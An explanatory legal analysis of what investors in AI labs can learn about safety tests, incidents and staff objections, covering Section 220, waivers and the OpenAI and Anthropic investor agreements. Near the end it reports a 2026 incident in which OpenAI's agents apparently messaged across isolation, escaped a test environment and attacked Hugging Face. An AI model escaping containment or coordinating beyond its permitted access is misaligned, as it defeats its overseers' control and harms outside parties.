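Even a clear waiver may fail if the stockholder didn't understand it. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a waiver of a different right, the right to have a court value one's shares after a merger. It stressed that the stockholders were sophisticated, had lawyers and bargaining power, and had received something valuable in return.

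In August 2026, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) applied the same reasoning to Section 220 in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*. Keesling, a healthcare executive and consultant, had received a ten-page option agreement with a section titled "Waiver of Statutory Information Rights". Mitchell refused to enforce the waiver against him. The wording was clear enough, but Keesling had no lawyer, hadn't negotiated the section and wasn't sure what stake he held in the company. Mitchell contrasted his case with *Bernstein v. MyJoVE*, decided a month earlier, in which the court held a stockholder to a general release he had negotiated through his lawyer.

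The example fund looks much more like the investors in *Manti* than like Keesling. It invested $500 million, and it would have confirmed in the contract that its lawyers had reviewed the waiver. If it signed NVCA's form unchanged, it should expect a court to enforce the waiver.

### Using California law instead

Many AI labs are headquartered in California, where section 1601 of the Corporations Code gives stockholders a separate right to inspect records. According to the California appellate opinion *Grove v. Juul Labs, Inc.*, this right applies to companies incorporated in other states if they have their main office in California or keep any records there.

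Daniel Grove, a former employee of the e-cigarette maker Juul, owned 5,000 shares and had signed agreements that waived his inspection rights under Section 220. In December 2019 he demanded records under California's section 1601, and Juul sued him in Delaware. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that inspection is part of a company's internal affairs, which are governed by the law of the state where it is incorporated. Grove could therefore seek records only under Delaware law and, because of a clause in Juul's charter, only in a Delaware court. The court didn't decide whether his waiver was valid because he hadn't yet made a demand under Section 220.

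A California appeal court took a different approach in 2026. David Salamon owned 11.11% of Orchid Global, a Delaware corporation run from San Francisco, whose bylaws sent disputes about its internal affairs to Delaware. AALRR's *Can a Delaware Forum Selection Clause Strip California Shareholders of Their Inspection Rights* explains that the court let Salamon's case continue in California. Orchid had to prove that he would lose none of his California rights by suing in Delaware, and it couldn't, because Delaware's law is now much narrower. In another case, the California Supreme Court is considering who has to prove this.

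A Californian investor in an AI lab might therefore do better to sue in California. California has no closed list of records like Delaware's, and a stockholder who wins can recover legal fees. But the investor would still have to argue that test results are among the "accounting books, records, and minutes" that section 1601 covers. NVCA's waiver also covers similar rights under other laws. AALRR reports that the California court treated the inspection rights as unwaivable. But *Salamon* concerned bylaws, and a lab would argue that a large fund can still give up the rights in a contract it negotiated. The lab could also sue first in Delaware, as Juul did.

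### Making the demand

A stockholder who still has the right must follow Section 220's procedure exactly. The law applies only to Delaware corporations, and other rules govern Delaware limited liability companies and corporations formed in Nevada or Texas. As the text on Counsel Stack sets out, the stockholder has to:

1. Write to the company's registered office in Delaware or its main place of business, and make the demand under oath. A statement under penalty of perjury is enough.
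2. Act in good faith and for a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to its interest as a stockholder.
3. Describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and ask only for records specifically related to the purpose.
4. Attach proof of ownership if someone else holds the shares on its behalf, and a power of attorney if a lawyer sends the demand.
5. Wait for an answer. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery.

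In *Floreani v. FloSports* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a stockholder can lose the case by failing to swear to the final version of the demand or by suing before the five-day response period ends, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*. Keesling, a stockholder, sent four demands, but only the last one counted because he owned no shares when he sent the first two and hadn't sworn to the third.

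Describing the records is easier. In *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, Magistrate Wright (2025) held in December that a demand is particular enough if the company can understand why the stockholder wants to inspect and what sort of documents to look for. The fund could therefore ask for "the report to executives on the 10 April incident" without knowing its title or author.

The company can restrict how the stockholder uses the records and black out parts unrelated to the stockholder's purpose. It can also require the stockholder to agree that all the records will count as part of any later complaint about the same matter. If the fund then quoted an alarming email from the records in a lawsuit, the lab could cite a reassuring one from the same set in its motion to dismiss.

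### Showing a credible basis for suspicion

Stockholders mostly use Section 220 to value their shares or to investigate possible wrongdoing. Valuing shares in a private company is a well-established purpose and requires no evidence of wrongdoing, but a stockholder who wants to investigate must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it.

In *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a stockholder investigate executives' pay because he had only a suspicion that it was too high. The court required some evidence of wrongdoing, though it called this the lowest possible burden of proof. The evidence can come from documents, testimony or logic, and the stockholder doesn't have to show that wrongdoing is probable.

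In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020), stockholders of a drug distributor sought its records to find out whether its leaders had ignored signs that customers were misusing its opioid painkillers. The company argued that the stockholders had to show they could win a lawsuit over such conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and required only evidence of possible mismanagement that would justify further investigation.

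An accident at an AI lab isn't wrongdoing in itself, so the fund would have to connect it to something the directors or executives did or failed to do. One possible connection is the directors' duty of oversight, described in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the case about listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court treated food safety as critical to a company that made only ice cream. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The stockholder had obtained board records under Section 220 before suing, and the lack of safety information in them helped his case most.

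A stockholder could argue that model safety is just as critical to a company that sells only AI models. Inspecting records would require only some evidence that the directors might have neglected their duty, while winning a lawsuit would require showing that they acted in bad faith, which is very difficult.

That evidence may come from the press. On 25 March 2026, in a case about the media company Paramount, a divided Delaware Supreme Court held that sufficiently reliable hearsay can support a credible basis, as the law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* adds that this can include news reports based on confidential sources. The ruling matters for AI labs because staff who worry about safety often speak to journalists anonymously. A court will consider evidence that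 appears after the demand only in exceptional circumstances, so the fund should gather what it can before sending the demand.

### What changed in March 2025

Until 2025, Section 220 didn't define "books and records". Courts usually began with formal board papers, but they could order the company to produce emails if those papers weren't enough, as in KT4's case against Palantir. Some inspections came close to the exchange of evidence in a full lawsuit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). Delaware's legislature amended the law on 25 March 2025 to address companies' complaints about the burden of these inspections, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Delaware Law Alert* (2025).

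Besides the stock ledger and the list of stockholders, a stockholder can now normally inspect only these records:

- the charter and current bylaws, with any agreements they incorporate
- minutes of stockholder meetings, and written consents, from the past three years
- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions
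- materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken" by it
- annual financial statements for the past three years
- agreements under section 122(18), such as one that gives an investor a personal veto
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

The three-year limits don't apply to board minutes and board materials, although Wright allowed Moran only three years of those too. The wording on board materials may cause more trouble. If the example lab's directors discussed the March release on 25 February but left the decision to the chief executive, the lab could argue that the board took no action, so the test summary in the board's papers is not on the list. The list would still include the minutes of the meeting.

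If a company has no board minutes, stockholder minutes or annual accounts, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent" to the extent necessary for the stockholder's purpose. Wright interpreted the term to mean documents from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things. If the example lab's directors approved the release in a group chat and nobody wrote minutes, the fund could ask for the chat. The rule doesn't cover missing board materials, so the fund couldn't use it to get the test results merely because management had never sent the directors a summary.

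A stockholder who wants any other record has to meet a stricter test. It needs a "compelling need" for the record, as well as "clear and convincing evidence" that it can't achieve its purpose without that particular document. Wright took "compelling need" to mean that the record is pivotal and that the stockholder can't get the information elsewhere. Clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable, which is far more than the stockholder needs to show a credible basis.

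Before the amendment, a board that avoided written discussion of safety risked having to hand over its emails, but now a stockholder has to prove why it needs the emails.

### How courts have applied the amendment

None of the early decisions described here concerns an AI lab or a safety dispute, and most are magistrates' reports. They do give some idea of what a stockholder can get from outside the list:

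| Case | What the stockholder wanted to do | Result for records outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project* (December 2025) | Value shares | Some ordered |
| *Moran v. Unation* (December 2025) | Value shares and investigate | Nearly all ordered, after the company failed to defend itself |
| *Mu v. GenScript* (February 2026) | Get bank statements, invoices and similar records | Refused |
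| *City of Pontiac v. Dayforce* (August 2026) | Investigate a merger | Informal messages refused, but forecasts shown to the board ordered |
| *Richards v. CNI Holdings* (August 2026) | Value shares | Some ordered |

Moran was Unation's former chief executive and its largest outside stockholder. Because the company never sent a lawyer to court, Wright accepted Moran's allegations as true and ordered the company to produce tax returns, valuation records and a fourth year of audited accounts. A well-funded AI lab would probably send a lawyer.

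The *Dayforce* case is the closest comparison for a fund that suspects wrongdoing. The software company Dayforce agreed in 2025 to sell itself to the investment firm Thoma Bravo for about $12.3 billion. Soon after the announcement, news articles quoted Dayforce's founder and chief executive, David Ossip, as saying, "I'm going nowhere." The following month, Dayforce told its stockholders that no executive had discussed future employment with Thoma Bravo before the deal was signed. Three stockholders asked for messages showing when Ossip had discussed his future role.

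In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.*, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) found a credible basis to investigate but refused access to the messages because the stockholders hadn't shown that they were the only meaningful source. The formal papers were enough to "frame" the question, even if they might not resolve it. Mitchell also refused to order notes or emails about private board sessions that had no separate minutes, because the stockholders were speculating that these records existed and contained anything more. The stockholders received the financial forecasts that the directors had reviewed at four meetings.

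In *Yingjun (Forest) Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery also concluded that the stockholder's full lawsuit removed his purpose for inspecting, even assuming it had been proper. An investor should therefore normally inspect records before suing.

Stockholders who wanted to value shares did better. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220 for the Scope of a Books and Records Demand* (2026) notes that in *Trematerra* the magistrate ordered the company to produce more valuation documents under the stricter test. In *Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), the stockholder's expert testified that he couldn't value the company reliably from what it had produced. The company's expert disagreed but admitted that more information could make a valuation more precise. Mitchell ordered the company to hand over some of the additional records and to pay the legal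 fees caused by its failure to produce its bylaws.

The example fund could also add valuation to its purposes and hire an expert. This might get it an estimate of what the April incident will cost the lab. It would probably not get the test transcripts, because an expert would struggle to argue that they are essential to valuing a $50 billion company.

### A demand after the April incident

Suppose the fund never signed a waiver. On 17 April, a newspaper reports that the lab's model helped an intruder break into a hospital network on 10 April. Two unnamed employees tell the paper that a safety lead had warned the chief executive about this danger in a memo before the release. On 27 April, the fund sends this demand:

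> We own 10 million preferred shares in the company. Our purpose is to investigate whether the company's directors and officers breached their duties in overseeing the safety of the model released on 1 March. We attach a newspaper report of 17 April, which describes an incident on 10 April and a written warning before the release. Under Section 220, we ask to inspect and copy (1) minutes since 1 January of every board or committee meeting that discussed the model's safety, the release or the incident, and records of any action taken; (2) materials given to the board or a committee in connection with those actions; (3) the safety team's final report on its tests of the model; (4) the log entry for the incident, any report on its causes, and earlier entries about the same kind of failure; and (5) the safety lead's memo to the chief executive, and any reply. Records 3 to 5 are necessary because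 board papers would not show what the officers knew. We will keep all records confidential, and the company may remove technical details that could help an attacker. I declare under penalty of perjury that these statements are true.

A person with authority at the fund would sign the demand and attach proof of ownership if necessary. The newspaper report should provide a credible basis if the court finds it reliable, because it describes a serious incident and a warning that an executive may have ignored. The fund's case would be weaker without the memo, since a criminal can misuse even a carefully tested model.

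The first two requests are for records on the statutory list, and the lab would have little reason to contest them. The other three requests would have to meet the stricter test.

**Test results.** The board papers of 22 February contained a two-page summary of the results, which the fund should receive if the board approved the release. If the directors also received the safety team's final report, the fund can argue that it resembles the forecasts in *Dayforce* and has a good chance of getting it. If they saw only the summary, the fund could argue that it needs the full report to learn whether management misled them. The lab would reply that the minutes and the summary already show what the board considered, and after *Dayforce* a court would probably agree. The fund is even less likely to get raw transcripts and scores for unreleased versions.

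**Incident log.** The fund should be able to get the minutes of any later meeting at which the directors discussed the incident. If they never discussed it, that would support a claim that the board had no system for hearing about dangers, much as in *Marchand*. The fund has some chance of getting the log entry for 10 April, because the newspaper report makes it very likely that a record exists and the board papers may not explain what happened. It has much less chance of getting earlier entries, because it can't show that there are any and a court could treat the request as speculation.

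**Written objection.** If the safety lead's memo was among the materials for a board decision, it is on the list. Otherwise the fund has to meet the stricter test, but it has a better argument than the stockholders had in *Dayforce*. It can name a single document, and two employees have apparently confirmed that the document exists. No other record is likely to show exactly what the chief executive was told, which is why the demand mentions officers as well as directors. The lab could answer that the newspaper has already revealed the warning and that the fund can frame its complaint without the memo, so the result is hard to predict. A request for every message in which staff criticised the release would almost certainly fail.

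Privilege could further reduce what an investor receives. In *GenScript*, the court accepted a narrow redaction of legal advice, and an AI lab would probably redact its lawyers' comments on the incident.

The lab would have until 4 May to answer, assuming no public holidays. It might hand over board papers fairly soon. Dayforce produced its first documents 17 days after the first stockholder's demand and finished about ten weeks later. If the lab refused and the fund sued on 5 May, the 60 to 90 days that Wright gives as the court's aim would end in July or early August. *Dayforce* took almost seven months from complaint to report. At that pace, the fund would get a report in late November, and review by a judge could take more time.

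The fund couldn't realistically have used Section 220 to stop the release. Even if it had somehow learned of the objection on 20 February and sent a demand that day, the lab could have waited until 27 February to reply, two days before the model came out.

### The statement from a public benefit corporation

Section 366 of the same Delaware law also requires the example lab, as a public benefit corporation, to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. Stockholders don't have to ask for it, give a purpose or show that anything went wrong. NVCA's waiver covers rights to inspect records, so it probably doesn't affect this duty.

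The statement has to include:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives
- an assessment of that success

Suppose the example lab's board sets the objective of testing every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and measures progress by the share of models tested. The lab could then accurately report that it had tested 100% of its models and met its objective, even if the March model had failed half the tests and the safety lead had objected. If the board had instead chosen the number of serious incidents as a standard, the lab would have to report that number.

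The statement may also arrive late. If the lab sent one two months before the release, the next might not come until 22 months after it. The law lets a company's charter or bylaws require more frequent statements, publication, or the use of an outside organisation's standard, but doesn't require any of these itself.

The fund should still keep each statement, because it might help with a later Section 220 demand. In *Dayforce*, the credible basis came largely from contradictions between what the company had told its stockholders and other evidence. If the lab had reported that it never released a model over its safety team's objections, the newspaper story about the memo would give the fund a similar contradiction to investigate.

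## What investors in OpenAI can see

OpenAI's contracts with its investors are private, so outsiders can only partly work out what they may read. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's undertakings to two state governments, a securities filing by Amazon, and reports by two competition regulators. None of these shows that any investor has a clear right to OpenAI's test results, incident log or written objections. Microsoft has probably come closest to having such a right, mainly because of its commercial agreements with OpenAI.

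### Before October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which set up a for-profit business in 2019 to take investors' money. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, this business was first a limited partnership and became a limited liability company (LLC) in 2023. Investors in an LLC are called members, and their rights depend mostly on the company's operating agreement.

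Section 18-305 of Delaware's LLC Act lets members request information about the company's business and finances for a purpose related to their investment. The company's manager may withhold trade secrets and any other information that the manager believes in good faith could damage the company if disclosed. Subsection (g) limits members to information that is "necessary and essential" to their purpose (Delaware Code, 2023). The operating agreement can restrict their rights further, either from the start or through a later amendment. All the members have to approve such an amendment unless the agreement allows an easier procedure, in which case a member can be outvoted and lose information rights, much as KT4 did at Palantir.

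Delaware judges have differed on whether an operating agreement can completely remove members' inspection rights. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC* describes a case in which two members wanted detailed information about their company. Elevate offered to let an accounting firm spend one day reviewing records Elevate had chosen. The members refused and sued. However, they had joined an operating agreement in which every member waived inspection rights as far as the law allowed, and the court found that members could waive them.

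In an earlier decision, *Durham v. Grapetree* (2019), the court read section 18-305 as allowing only "reasonable" changes to the right. *Is a Limited Partner's Waiver of Their Statutory Right*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, discusses a similar law on limited partnerships and suggests that legislators would have used the word "eliminate" if they had wanted to allow a complete waiver. It also finds support for the opposite view.

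OpenAI could therefore probably have limited its members to the information its operating agreement promised them, and that agreement is private. The CMA found that members could vote only on matters related to typical financial protections, while a manager owned by the nonprofit ran the business. In October 2024, OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion by selling convertible interests to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. Until those interests converted, the investors' access to information would have depended on contracts that are also private.

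### From members to stockholders

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, its charter is 30 pages long and authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares. Anyone can order a copy from the state to check which decisions need investors' consent. The change affected investors in several ways:

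| | Limited liability company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| What investors own | Membership or convertible interests | Stock |
| Right to information under Delaware law | Section 18-305, as restricted by the operating agreement | Section 220, unless the investor has waived it |
| Reports on the company's mission | No general duty for an ordinary LLC | A statement to stockholders at least every two years, and a public report every year |
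| Who appoints the board | The nonprofit controls the manager | The nonprofit appoints the directors |

The change may have improved investors' access to records under Section 220, but it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's investors had to sign the standard waiver of those rights. Investors with at least a 2% stake also gained the right to sue if the directors neglect the company's public purpose. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking, that stake would be worth $25 billion.

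The yearly public report is one of the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits and had to be satisfied with the change. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, though the memorandum doesn't say that this power is exclusive. It holds both powers through a special class of shares, Class N.

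An investor can't get a board seat at OpenAI in the usual way, by having the other stockholders promise to vote for its candidate. The foundation could appoint someone from an investment firm, but under the *Icahn* decision that person normally couldn't share board papers with the firm unless they also managed the fund that owned the shares.

The foundation also has vetoes that investors might have wanted. As long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to sell the company, change the mission or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors. OpenAI's investors may have vetoes of their own, but the memorandum doesn't cover them.

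In some ways, the attorney general of California has better access than an ordinary stockholder. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission. An investor would need something like a management rights letter to get similar regular meetings. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so investors can't use it to demand the same information.

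### The foundation's safety committee

Under a further condition listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

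If the example fund owned shares in OpenAI, the rule would affect how it should argue for delaying a release. To get the test results under the standard inspection clause, the fund has to show that it wants them to monitor its investment. But if it then asked the directors to delay the release because lawsuits might lower the share price, they would have to ignore that reason, so the fund would need to argue that the model was dangerous to the public.

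The rule could also help a stockholder who still had Section 220 rights. If there were evidence that the directors had released a model early to please investors before a financing round, they might have broken the company's charter, and that possible wrongdoing would be a reason to inspect the board's records. At most other companies, a stockholder would have little basis for objecting that the directors had considered profit.

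The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, not the corporation's, oversees these decisions. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives any safety information its directors get.

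This arrangement may keep stockholders from getting important documents. If managers send a full test report only to the foundation's committee, the report isn't part of the corporation's board materials covered by Section 220. OpenAI would presumably keep a copy, but to get it a stockholder would have to meet the stricter requirements for other records.

The two boards also have nearly the same members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control, reported that Kolter was still the only director on the foundation's board who wasn't also on the corporation's. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director within a year of the change. Managers could therefore brief almost every director at a foundation meeting and leave little in the corporation's minutes. Nothing public shows that OpenAI does this, but a stockholder who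 found no discussion of safety in those minutes couldn't conclude that the directors had heard nothing about it.

### What Microsoft could learn

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion by the end of 2024. Its early agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. According to the CMA, Microsoft never used this right, and the companies left it out of their 2023 agreements.

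A director of its own could have been useful to Microsoft in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board did not consult Microsoft and told it less than an hour before announcing the decision. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and only supplier of computing power, and it was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, but it had no warning of a dispute between them and the board.

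Altman returned within days, and in December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. It gave this up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's promise of "regular stakeholder meetings" covering the company's mission and cooperation on safety and security. OpenAI can choose what it presents at these meetings, so they are a weak substitute for the board papers an observer would receive.

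The investor Reid Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI's nonprofit for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Microsoft hadn't appointed him to OpenAI's board, so he would normally have had to keep OpenAI's confidential information from Microsoft.

Microsoft's commercial agreements have probably given it far more technical information than its observer seat did. Under new terms announced by OpenAI (2025) in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to:

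- OpenAI's models and products through 2032
- the confidential research methods behind the models until the end of 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has developed AGI, if that happens sooner.

Microsoft's research rights include models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft also keeps rights to the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

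With the weights, Microsoft could test a model itself and choose its own questions, which in some ways would be better than reading OpenAI's results. It might also be able to test a model that is never released to the public. But its tests wouldn't show what OpenAI's staff had found or which worrying results they had decided to ignore. A right to use OpenAI's technology also doesn't necessarily oblige OpenAI to hand over every document about it. The 2023 agreements required OpenAI to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA removed the details from its published decision because they were commercially confidential.

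The FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI alongside Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies could get access to the labs' models, development methods, and processes for testing and releasing models. At least one partner had advance notice of important decisions, and at least one saw weekly revenue figures. In at least one partnership, employees could work inside the other company's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

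The staff anonymized most of these findings, so readers usually can't tell which ones apply to Microsoft. Because they were studying competition, they also had little reason to ask about incident logs or employees' objections. But if Microsoft had engineers working inside OpenAI's teams, those engineers might well have heard colleagues argue against a release before any stockholder knew of the dispute.

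A purely financial investor can't easily get the same access as Microsoft. Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train its models, and in October 2025 it owned about 27% of the company, a stake worth about $135 billion. The example fund could offer only money, and much less than Microsoft could.

### What newer investors sign

The clearest public evidence about newer investors is Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 February, which Amazon filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agreement commits Amazon to buy about 50.9 million preferred shares in addition to an initial 21.8 million, and requires it to join OpenAI's "IRA", the usual abbreviation for an investors' rights agreement.

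OpenAI therefore appears to have an investors' rights agreement, but the letter doesn't reproduce it. Outsiders don't know how many shares an investor needs to qualify for reports, or whether the inspection clause lets OpenAI withhold anything confidential. If the threshold were even 0.1% of the company, an investor would need a stake worth $1.25 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. The example fund's $500 million would be too little, so the fund should ask what the threshold is before it pays.

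Amazon also has a separate "Investment Letter" with OpenAI. This may be a side letter with further information rights, but its text isn't part of the filing either. Amazon doesn't have to buy the remaining shares unless OpenAI has kept its promises in that letter in all material respects.

Amazon is buying its OpenAI shares in stages, and at each stage OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must certify that the company's earlier statements about its business are still true. Apart from a few fundamental statements, an error matters only if it would reasonably be expected to have a "Material Adverse Effect", which usually means serious harm to the business as a whole. A safety incident costing $100 million probably wouldn't qualify, because that is less than 0.01% of OpenAI's target valuation. If OpenAI has already gone public, the certificate covers only some of the fundamental statements.

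Amazon will also get notice from OpenAI of a stock market listing. If Amazon has not bought all the shares by then, it has to buy the rest, but no sooner than four weeks after the notice. Amazon might therefore learn of the listing plans before the public does, though it would learn nothing about the safety of a model.

People who invest through pooled vehicles are in a weaker position. In August 2025, OpenAI warned about firms selling stakes in such vehicles without its permission. It said nobody could transfer its shares, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that it would not recognise unauthorised sales. A member of an unapproved vehicle might therefore have no valid claim to shares or information. Members of an approved vehicle still depend on its manager for information.

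### Losing access by investing in a rival

OpenAI has also used access to information to discourage some investors from backing its competitors. The evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the rival lab xAI. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online summary of the case, describes a sworn statement by Altman about the October 2024 financing. Altman denied making investors promise not to invest in xAI, but he acknowledged that OpenAI had told certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose their information rights if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors.

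This shows that at least some of OpenAI's investors had continuing access to confidential information in 2024, but it doesn't show what kind. The information could have been budgets and sales forecasts, with no safety records.

OpenAI had apparently considered asking new investors for more: a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* appears to reproduce messages from the trial, including an undated one in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was strong enough to ask for this and that very few companies ever could. The message doesn't show whether OpenAI did ask.

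The summary of Altman's statement doesn't define "non-passive". The word usually describes an investor that tries to influence a company, for example through a board seat. OpenAI's rule might be stricter than the standard exclusion of Competitors if an observer seat or regular meetings with a rival's managers were enough to make an investment non-passive.

A lab has good reason for such a rule, because an investor could pass one lab's methods to another, even by accident. But the rule makes it harder for an investor to compare safety across labs. If the example fund got test results from a second lab by negotiating for influence there, it could lose whatever it received from OpenAI.

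Amazon would be a difficult case. By the FTC's figures, it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before it bought shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic were developing chips together. According to press reports cited by the FTC staff, Amazon's Anthropic shares had no voting rights, so it could have argued that the investment was passive. OpenAI may also have made an exception for Amazon or limited what it could see, but the public documents don't show how OpenAI handled the case.

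### Test results, incidents and objections

The safety committee can get more than the selected test results that OpenAI publishes. Not For Private Gain reports Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information or data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. The committee evidently receives or requests material before a release, when it can still affect the decision. The testimony does not show that investors saw the same material or knew about the delays when they happened.

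The example fund would have its best chance of seeing full test results if it asked before investing, while OpenAI still needed its money. Afterwards, OpenAI could probably refuse under the standard inspection clause.

A serious incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much an incident log could have told investors. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain gives these dates, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures:

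| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from each other begin exchanging messages |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |

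If staff recorded the suspicious activity and the crash at the time, the log contained at least two warnings more than two weeks before the disclosure. An investor who read it on 5 July could have asked why OpenAI was about to resume the tests. The standard quarterly accounts would not have helped, because they would have covered only the period up to 30 June and would have been due by 14 August, more than three weeks after the public found out.

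The public record doesn't show whether any investor knew earlier. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible for the attack, so it couldn't have told investors this immediately, but it could have told them about the problems inside the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the safety committee had heard about the earlier failures.

A stockholder who hadn't waived Section 220 could now use OpenAI's disclosures as evidence that its managers might have ignored a warning, which might justify inspecting the board's minutes. But OpenAI has said that the foundation's safety committee will oversee the investigation into the attack, so some of the most useful records may belong to the foundation, in which investors own no stock.

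The group wants OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to explain how the company kept the committee informed about incidents. The memorandum requires the report to show progress towards the mission, but it doesn't require a list of incidents. OpenAI could therefore leave out the internal warnings and still argue that it had complied.

Written objections are the hardest of the three records to get at OpenAI. None of the public agreements requires the company to share them with investors, or even with the safety committee. OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack, but an investor would have had to ask OpenAI whether he or his staff had objected to the tests in writing, and the company may have had no duty to answer.

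## What investors in Anthropic could see before it went public

OpenAI's contracts with its investors are private, but Anthropic published many of its own shortly before it listed, in a registration statement of 26 October 2026 with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google among exhibits 4.1 to 4.7. Less than three weeks earlier, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), had still described the investors' rights agreement as non-public. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so outsiders had 24 days to read the agreement before the listing, when such rights normally end.

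### What the investors' rights agreement can settle

Only the exhibit itself can settle what Anthropic promised its investors. A company that could raise $65 billion in one round may have given most of them less than NVCA's form does, and its largest investors more, so it would be unsafe to assume that any standard term applied. A former investor comparing the exhibit with the form would want to check:

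- How many shares did a Major Investor need? At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the example fund's $500 million would have bought about 0.05% of the company. A threshold of 0.1% would have excluded it.
- Did Anthropic owe investors anything besides accounts, share counts and the budget? A duty to report major events could have covered a serious safety incident.
- Could Anthropic refuse an inspection because a document was merely confidential, as it could under NVCA's form?
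- Did the agreement name any investor that could send an observer to board meetings?
- Did investors waive Section 220? Under the standard waiver, they would have got this right back at the listing.
- Which terms outlasted the listing? NVCA names registration rights among the most common subjects of these agreements. They let investors make the company register their shares for public sale, so they are most useful after a listing. The fact that Anthropic filed the agreement therefore doesn't show that any right to information continued.

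The last private investors had little time to use any information rights they got. On 28 May 2026, Gunderson Dettmer (2026) announced that it had represented Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, the four lead investors in the $65 billion round. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) reports that Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June. If Anthropic's agreement had NVCA's clause on pausing reports before a filing, and the confidential draft counted as a filing, the company could have withheld regular reports from the day these investors paid. They would have depended on what they had learned before signing and on any right to inspect.

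People who invested through pooled vehicles that Anthropic had not approved may have had no information rights at all. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, repeats Anthropic's warning that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in it, would be void without Anthropic's approval.

### The investors' only director

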